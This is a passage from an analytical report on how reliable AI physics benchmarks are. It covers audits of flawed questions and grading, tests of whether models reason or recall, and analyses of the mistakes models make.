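| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 32.3 | 67.5 | 87.5 |

Scores on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and CMT-Benchmark still rise even under this strict scoring. On CMT-Benchmark, the team excluded only one question and used the same LLM judge before and after, so the rise comes from the repaired questions and corrected reference answers. The CritPt figure includes as failures the two challenges that the team excluded and the 14 that nobody reviewed.

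On HLE-Physics, the whole increase in score comes from excluding questions. GPT-5.6-Sol earned credit equivalent to about 95 of 202 questions before the audit and 91 of 116 after it. UGPhysics shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The team's choice of HLE-Physics questions also largely determined the corrected pass@4. The 116 remaining questions are the 104 that GPT-5.6-Sol had solved at least once in the selection run and 12 that it had failed but that had no defect. A pass@4 of around 90% was therefore almost guaranteed, and the published figure is 91.4%. The corrected mean@4 of 78.7% is more informative because it measures how consistently the model solves questions that it can solve.

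Ansari and colleagues reply that for many of the excluded questions the model's answer was right and the reference answer was wrong, so the exclusions don't just remove questions the model can't do. If they are correct, counting exclusions as failures is much too harsh, and the model's true ability is closer to the corrected score. Either way, the HLE-Physics result depends on whether the 86 excluded questions were defective.

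### How reliable the verdicts are

Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56 of them (28.6%). A third review settled each disagreement. The other 54 questions had only one reviewer. Two people assigning labels at random in the final proportions (57% benchmark error, 38% grader error, 5% model error) would agree about 47% of the time. The reviewers agreed 71% of the time, which is better than chance but lower than one would want for a set of corrections this large.

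Of the 56 disagreements, 34 don't affect the main finding. In those, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither thought the model was at fault. The other 22 were about whether the model had made a mistake, and 13 of those were on HLE-Physics.

These 13 give a rough limit on how far the HLE-Physics score could fall. Suppose the third review had decided that all 13 were model errors. The team would have kept those questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol would have earned nothing on them, giving

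91.25 / (116 + 13) = 70.7%

instead of 78.7%. Some of the 13 may already be among the eight confirmed model errors, in which case the fall would be smaller. Even 70.7% is far above the original 47.3%. But this assumes that the two reviewers were right whenever they agreed.

That assumption is open to question, because every reviewer of these four benchmarks saw an AI-written opinion and the model's own response before deciding. Two people who read the same persuasive but mistaken argument may both accept it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The risk is greatest for questions that supposedly lack an assumption, where a model can always argue that the question was ambiguous. Ansari and colleagues say that people made or verified all the final labels and that the reviewers attested to taking full responsibility for them. Having some reviewers judge the same questions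 without the AI opinion would show how much that opinion influences reviewers.

Reviewing only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed has little effect on its corrected score. Some of the questions it passed probably also have wrong reference answers, which the model happened to match, perhaps because it had memorized a published mistake. If the team removed 10 defective questions from the 104 that the model passed on HLE-Physics, the score would hardly change, because the numerator and denominator would both shrink.

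The effect on other models could be larger. A model that answered such a question correctly would still lose credit, while GPT-5.6-Sol would keep it. Before the audit, Kimi K3 scored 47.0% on HLE-Physics and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol led by almost six points, and part of that lead could come from the choice of questions.

### CritPt without its official answers

CritPt's official answers are secret, so the Yale reviewers solved the challenges themselves, and an LLM judge compared the models' answers with theirs. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges, equivalent to 46.25 challenges. After the team repaired 19 challenges and excluded two, the model scored 87.5%, equivalent to 47.25 out of 54. The defects in the questions, including the missing spin convention, thus had little effect on its score.

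The reviewed challenges may have been easier than the other 14, but that can't explain much of the jump from 32.3% to 82.6%. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score is equivalent to 22.6 challenges out of 70. Even if all of these had been among the 56 reviewed, its score on that subset would have been only 40%.

Tools probably helped too, because GPT-5.6-Sol could run code in the audit, while Artificial Analysis tests models on the original CritPt without an agent program. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, so its scores are easier to compare. Its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, and the choice of challenges could have raised it to 23% at most, so most of the increase must come from the reference answers and the grading. Either the official grader rejected many correct answers, or the audit accepted many wrong ones.

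Some CritPt answers are long formulas with awkward coefficients, and an LLM judge could easily miss a wrong term in one. Reviewers could also use AI tools while deriving their own answers, and a reviewer who relied on a model similar to the one being graded might repeat its mistakes. The team had no official answers to check against.

The CritPt team does not appear to have replied directly to the audit, but its later changes support the view that the original scores were too low. On the corrected CritPt v2, seven leading models would each score at least 43% with the official grading server, higher than any score on the original version. Some of the difference may come from models being able to run code on v2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the team also made its grading more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model in November 2026.

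Ansari and colleagues describe a separate audit by Anthropic. Its experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. This is similar to GPT-5.6-Sol's 87.5%, but the corrected questions and the judge were different, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Both audits found defects in a large share of the challenges, 44% in Anthropic's and 38% in Yale's.

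The leading models' true scores on well-stated CritPt challenges are probably far above 35%. How close they are to 90% will stay uncertain until someone grades the same answers against both the official references and the Yale ones. If the Yale reviewers' answers are right, GPT-5.6-Sol's 67.5% is a reasonable low estimate, because all unreviewed and excluded challenges were counted as failures.

### Human scores were not re-graded

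The audit corrected only the models' scores, so the corrected figures are not comparable with earlier human scores. This matters most for PHYBench, where students scored 61.9% in 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9%. The same program graded both, and the audit shows that the program rejects many correct answers from models.

The program can't have rejected as large a share of the students' right answers as it did of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Before the audit, that model got credit for only about a third of its right answers, and at that rate the students' true score would have been well over 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got credit for about 60% of its right answers. If the same was true of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that model's true score in 2025 would have been about 62%, the same as the students'. This is a rough guess, because the two models may write formulas differently and the audit covered just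 100 of the 500 questions. But the students' lead in 2025 may have been much smaller than it looked.

### Audits of other benchmarks

Other teams had found similar problems in Humanity's Last Exam before the Yale audit. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The Yale reviewers' figure for physics, 43%, is higher, but it also counts ambiguous questions. As Ansari and colleagues note, *HLE-Verified* also reported in early 2026 that models' scores rose substantially after experts corrected the questions.

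The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since produced a cleaned-up version called HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 of the original 2,500 questions, which they refined with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its overall index of model ability.

Similar defects turn up in mathematics, where answers are usually easier to check. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected 135 problems across all four tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 350 very hard mathematics problems, and removed another 12. Together these make up about 42% of the benchmark, close to the figures for HLE-Physics and CritPt. All three benchmarks use original problems by specialists, whose answers few people other than the author can check.

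Corrections can also miss defects. OpenAI released a human-checked version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark in 2024, and later audits found more errors in it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that such errors may be hard to eliminate as benchmarks grow. They also warn that training models to score well on flawed questions may teach them wrong physics, because it would reward matching a wrong reference answer and penalise a correct derivation.

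## Evidence on whether right answers come from reasoning

A model can reach a right final answer by deriving it from physical laws, repeating a solution from its training data, or taking a shortcut, such as ruling out the wrong options on a multiple-choice question. Scores based only on final answers don't distinguish between these methods. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by comparing models' results on public and new problems, altering problems, and studying models' mistakes and working. Memorized answers alone are unlikely to explain the best 2026 models' results, because one of them does about as well when researchers change the physics of a published result. But even the best models sometimes solve a more familiar problem instead of the one they were given.

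### Public problems and new ones

Nobody has measured how many of the PHYSICS 2026 problems are in models' training data. A direct check would require searching that data, which most developers keep private. An indirect check is to compare a model's scores on problems that were online before its training with its scores on equally hard problems that weren't.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) tested five models on 214 university-level mathematical proof problems, of which 88 were online and 126 were not. The models' average score was 0.826 out of 1 on the online problems and 0.809 on the others, and no single model had a statistically significant gap. A large effect from a problem being online is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could go unnoticed. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the 95% margin on its gap would be about 0.08. Memorization may also help less with proofs,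 where graders look for a complete argument, than with physics problems that need only a final answer.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that extra training raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two problem sets adapted from public material, and by 5.7 points on TPBench, whose problems are private. Because the gain was similar on private problems, the extra training did not work mainly by teaching the model published solutions. The comparison does not show whether the model had memorized any of the public problems before that training.

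A near-perfect score can also raise suspicion of memorization. When Qiu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash 16 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, it averaged above 99%, and they thought it might have memorized some of the problems. But a strong enough model would also get almost everything right on a new exam, as six models did on the 2026 International Physics Olympiad.

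### Changing the numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem should expose a model that has memorized the answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote a program for *ABench-Physics* that changes the numbers in 100 problems of moderate difficulty. The solution method stays the same, so a model that derives its answers should do equally well on the altered problems. The first release had three variants of each problem.

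The 15 models tested scored an average of 22.5 points lower on the altered problems. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 75% to 53%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 77% to 55%. The team concluded that the models often relied on superficial pattern matching.

The scoring rule makes this conclusion hard to defend. A model earned credit for an original problem with one right answer, but for an altered problem it had to solve every variant. Suppose a model solves each version of each problem 75% of the time. If its successes are independent, it solves all three variants only

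0.75³ = 42%

of the time. If it always solves either all the variants of a problem or none, the figure is 75%. Gemini's 53% is between these limits, and the same is true of all 15 models. The results are therefore consistent with models solving the altered versions as often as the originals, and also with a real fall in accuracy. The average score over the variants would have shown which.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and modified school mathematics problems. The modifications, such as new names or numbers, did not change the method. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the modified problems. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest current model line, so this suggests that changed numbers are no longer much of an obstacle on easy problems. It is weak evidence about physics problems that require page-long solutions.

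To separate recall from reasoning, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, built 144 pairs of problems from different sciences that need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas from PV = nRT in one problem and the acidity of a solution from a chemistry formula in the other. They compared models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning corrected a wrong answer in 69 pairs, and in 63 of these it helped with only one of the two problems. They concluded that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts, since better logic should have helped with both problems.

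Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. Five comparisons of 144 pairs give 720 chances for a gain, and gains occurred in only 69 of them, about a tenth. If each problem had an independent 5% chance of a gain, about two of the 69 pairs would have gains on both problems, compared with the actual six. The data therefore don't show that reasoning works mainly as recall. The problems were also short and mostly multiple choice.

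### Changing the physics

A harder test changes the physics so that a familiar formula no longer applies. Some early models failed even mild versions. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, they repeatedly used the standard Lorentz transformation, which converts positions and times between moving observers, on a problem that needed its inverse. They probably did this because physics texts print the standard form much more often.

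Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, built a benchmark around this idea. In 63 problems, the solver must derive a published result in theoretical physics. In another 43, the team changed a condition in a published study, and the solver must work out the consequences. One of these takes a mathematical model in which two solutions of an equation merge, and makes two such mergers happen at the same point. The original formulas fail there, and the solver must find new ones.

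The table shows strict accuracy, in percent, for four of the five models.

| Model | Published results | Changed conditions, no tools | Changed conditions, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.1 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.0 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.4 | 18.6 | 39.5 |

The two sets contain different problems, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't reflect only the change in conditions. But if the second set were simply harder, every model should have done worse on it. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 34 points lower, about twice the margin of error. Recall of published derivations therefore can't be the main source of GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but it may account for more of Qwen3.7-Max's.

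Calculation mistakes probably explain part of the weaker models' losses. When the models could use symbolic-computation and search tools, calculation errors on the changed problems fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. With these tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, solved 33 of the 43 problems, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other researchers invent the physics altogether. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in everyday language, without stating their laws. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and in the third, "Decay World", every directly measurable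 quantity loses 1% of its value per second.

A model had to infer the rules from 10 to 12 observations, write them in a usable form, and then predict what would happen in new situations. Each model made five attempts per world. Together, the models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and none in the third.

In the first world, Gemini reverted to ordinary mechanics in four of its five attempts. In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they used standard formulas. For example, a 1% smaller orbit has a period about 1.5% shorter under ordinary orbital mechanics, but 1% shorter in Decay World.

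The pass rates understate how well the models did the physics. GPT-5.5 got the rules and predictions right in all five attempts at the first world, but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If only the physics counted, the three models would have passed 9 of 15 attempts at that world. The models also could not use certain words, such as "friction" and "energy", even to say that the concept did not apply. With only five attempts per model, differences between the models are uncertain.

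Two other 2026 benchmarks let models run experiments in simulated worlds with altered laws. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the strongest of eleven frontier models worked out the laws of only half of the 22 worlds, and the models consistently failed where something hidden, such as invisible matter, affected the motion. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, twelve models explored without a research task or any hint that the laws were unusual, and only one made discoveries. Both are much less like an exam than PHYRD, because the solver has to decide what to measure.

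### Planting a mistake in the solution

Another way to see whether a model follows the physics is to give it a half-finished solution with a deliberate mistake. Qiu and colleagues did this in 2025 with a problem in which the solver must find the temperature of Mars's atmosphere. The atmosphere's density at height h is ρ₀(1 + h/R)^(1−n), where R is the planet's radius.

The weight of the gas determines how the pressure P falls with height:

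dP/dh = −(density) × g, where g = GM/(R + h)².

Combining this with the ideal gas law gives

T = μGM / (nk(R + h)),

where μ is the molar mass of the gas and k is the gas constant. The researchers changed the formula for g in the partial solution and told the model to continue. If the square is missing, for instance, the rest of the calculation gives the same temperature at every height.

The table shows how often five of the models still reached the right answer, in percent.

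| Model | No partial solution | Square missing | (R − h)² | h missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 93 | 95 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 98 | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 64 | 39 | 37 |
| o1-preview | 94 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66 | 0 | 97 | 0 |

Checking units is enough to detect the missing square but not the missing h, which requires the solver to notice that gravity weakens with height. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 caught mistakes mainly by checking units and special cases, which they called "pseudo-genuine" reasoning. That label seems too harsh, because physicists routinely check their work the same way.

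The experiment has other weaknesses. All the planted mistakes were in one problem, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 97% when the partial solution had a wrong sign but 66% with no partial solution, which is hard to explain. The instruction to continue may also have led some models to accept the mistake. In one published response, the model identified the missing square but considered continuing because the user had told it to. The models were all from 2025 or earlier.

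Newer evidence suggests that models are poor at finding their own mistakes. In the study of imaginary worlds, each model reviewed its own work at the end. In every world, the models reported no error in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

### A mid-ranked model's mistakes

Qiu and colleagues looked for the first mistake in seven older models' solutions to 50 problems. Between 79% and 96% of first mistakes came after the model had understood the situation correctly. Of these, 87% to 99% came from adding a wrong equation, such as conservation of angular momentum when a magnetic field was exerting a torque, and the rest came from algebra. These models were better at manipulating equations than at choosing them.

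Zhao and colleagues analysed the wrong answers that Qwen3.5-9B gave on PHYSICS 2026. They excluded problems on which the model ran out of tokens, then selected 173 wrong answers from 118 problems where the cause of the error was clear.

| Type of mistake | Answers | Share (%) | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong law or missing physical effect | 40 | 23.1 | 31 |
| Misread figure | 35 | 20.2 | 14 |
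| Calculation | 28 | 16.2 | 23 |
| Right physics, wrong form of answer | 28 | 16.2 | 22 |
| Unjustified assumption | 19 | 11.0 | 18 |
| Misunderstood question | 19 | 11.0 | 15 |
| Incomplete answer | 4 | 2.3 | 4 or fewer |

Two circuit problems account for 17 of the 35 answers in the second row, so misread figures are less common than their share suggests. The fourth row also includes answers whose physics was correct. In one, the model correctly calculated a neutrino's minimum momentum as about 10 keV/c, then reported it as "≈ 0" with the calculated value in brackets.

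An example of an unjustified assumption concerns an observer who moves at speed v along a straight line. The line passes a distance d from a light source of frequency f. The solver must find the frequency f′ that the observer measures at a distance x beyond the closest point. The observer is then moving away from the source at

u = vx/√(x² + d²),

so the waves arrive at a rate f(1 − u/c) by the source's clock. The observer's clock runs slow by the factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), so the observer counts more waves per second:

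f′ = γf(1 − u/c).

Qwen3.5-9B left out the Lorentz factor γ. It mentioned a relativistic formula in its working, but then guessed that the problem came from Chapter 3 of a textbook, where "the classical approximation is the standard expected answer". Nothing in the problem implies that the observer is slow. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so the model's answer is 20% too low.

The relativistic formula in its working, f√((1 − u/c)/(1 + u/c)), would also have been wrong, because it holds only for motion straight towards or away from the source. At the closest point, where u is zero, it gives f instead of γf.

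A final-answer score can hide the use of recall. In this case, the model chose its approximation by guessing what a textbook would expect, and a correct guess would have earned full credit. In another example, the figure labelled the inner radius of a pair of cylinders b and the outer radius a, but the model used the usual order, with a inside. Both times, the model mistakenly replaced the stated problem with a more conventional one. Zhao and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such substitutions are.

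### What a leading model still gets wrong

After correcting the six benchmarks in their audit, Ansari and colleagues looked at the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong in at least three of four attempts. These made up 45 of the 462 remaining questions, or about 10%, and 19 of them were from HLE-Physics. The team describes three recurring kinds of mistake but doesn't say how many questions fall under each.

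Sometimes the model answered a related question. In quantum field theory, physicists draw diagrams to organise a calculation and divide each diagram's contribution by a number called its symmetry factor. One question required the sum of several symmetry factors. In all four attempts the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but it gave

1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 ≈ 0.09.

Physicists usually need the reciprocals in real calculations, which may be why the model added them. In a problem about light passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

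It also overlooked cases that a question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question was about whether a material was superconducting. The question allowed the strength t with which electrons hop between atoms to be zero. In that case the electrons may form pairs but can't move, so the material can't superconduct. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the material was superconducting.

The third kind of mistake was using a correct result where it doesn't apply. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four attempts took the rule that the centre of mass follows the original path and applied it to the places where the fragments landed. The rule holds only until the first fragment hits the ground.

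A simple case shows the difference. Suppose a projectile is moving horizontally at speed u at height H when it splits into equal halves, one thrown straight up and the other straight down, each with extra speed w. Both halves keep the horizontal speed u, but they land at different times. The average of their landing distances is

u√(w² + 2gH)/g,

while the unbroken projectile would have travelled u√(2gH)/g. If w² = 2gH, the average is 41% larger than the centre-of-mass rule predicts.

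On another question, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a published paper that was correct but dealt with a slightly different quantity. This is the clearest sign of recall among these examples. The other mistakes show that the model knew the relevant physics but did not check it against the exact wording. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that small departures from textbook problems similarly misled weaker models. The leading models still make these mistakes, but far fewer than the older ones did.

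### Grading the working

A correct derivation is better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer alone. The most reliable way to check a derivation is to have people mark it, as in the University College London study described earlier.

Marking by hand is slow, so some benchmarks automate it. PRISM-Physics, which Ansari and colleagues audited only for its final answers, represents a solution as a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. In the capacitor problem at the start of this report, the constant A depends on the boundary condition and Gauss's law, the fields depend on A, and the capacitance depends on the fields. If a solver uses the wrong area in Gauss's law, a grader can use the graph to trace the four wrong answers to that step and still give credit for the boundary condition. The grader can also check whether the steps that should come before a right answer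 are present.

On PHYRD, a solver must give the correct final formula, justify it, and state when it applies. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong in the published results, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, for example because it stated a result without the required derivation. Some of these unsupported results would probably have counted as correct under final-answer grading. GLM-5.2 got 47 parts wrong, 29 of them because of calculation mistakes.

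Across all five models, 133 responses fell short on the published results, and 78 of those missed only one part. A physicist could often fix such a solution quickly, but would first have to find the error.

Automatically grading the steps of a solution is less reliable than checking its final answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLM judges in physics depends strongly on the type of task and is highest when there is a definite answer to compare with. PhysElite's LLM judges also differed from a human expert when scoring solution steps. Dong Zhang found that two LLM judges that agreed well on one imaginary world did not necessarily agree on the next. When more than a quarter of the verdicts differed, Zhang sent the disputed cases to a person.

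A sound derivation doesn't rule out memorization, because textbooks and solution manuals print derivations as well as answers. It is strong evidence of reasoning only when the problem is new or modified.

### From set problems to research

New research problems are the hardest test of whether a model can reason beyond its training data. Some parts of research resemble exam problems because the method is known and only the system is new. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) tested whether one leading model could find the number of degrees of freedom in modified theories of gravity that nobody had analysed before. This is the number of independent ways in which the fields can vary (two in standard gravity). The model solved most of the problems when given a computer-algebra program and some worked examples. It could not have memorized the answers, but the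 examples showed it the method.

Open problems are different because nobody knows whether a given method will work. The Yale team's agent systems did not fully solve any they tried. Ansari and colleagues suggest that physics needs skills beyond mathematics, such as modeling a situation and deciding which assumptions are appropriate.

Physicists have also reported successes. Ansari and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which models helped to derive new results with expert guidance or outside checks: Matthew Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-parameter Sudakov shoulder using effective field theory*, a particle physics calculation, and *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery*, by Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff. They also cite *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by Alfredo Guevara and colleagues, as an example of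 physicists' good experience with the models. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and the amplitudes give the probabilities of their collisions.

These reports are compatible with the failures the Yale team found, because an expert who guides a model can choose a promising problem, reject a bad approach and recognise a wrong result. Exam problems leave out these parts of research. Dong Zhang similarly writes that in AI's successes in science so far, people supplied the theoretical framework and often a way to check the answer. As far as Zhang knows, no AI system has gone from raw observations to a complete theory on its own.

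The successes also don't show how often models fail, because physicists rarely publish papers about calculations that an AI system couldn't finish. The Yale attempts include failures but cover only a few problems and one family of models. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to publish a list of open problems before testing models on them, then report every result, including how much help each system had.
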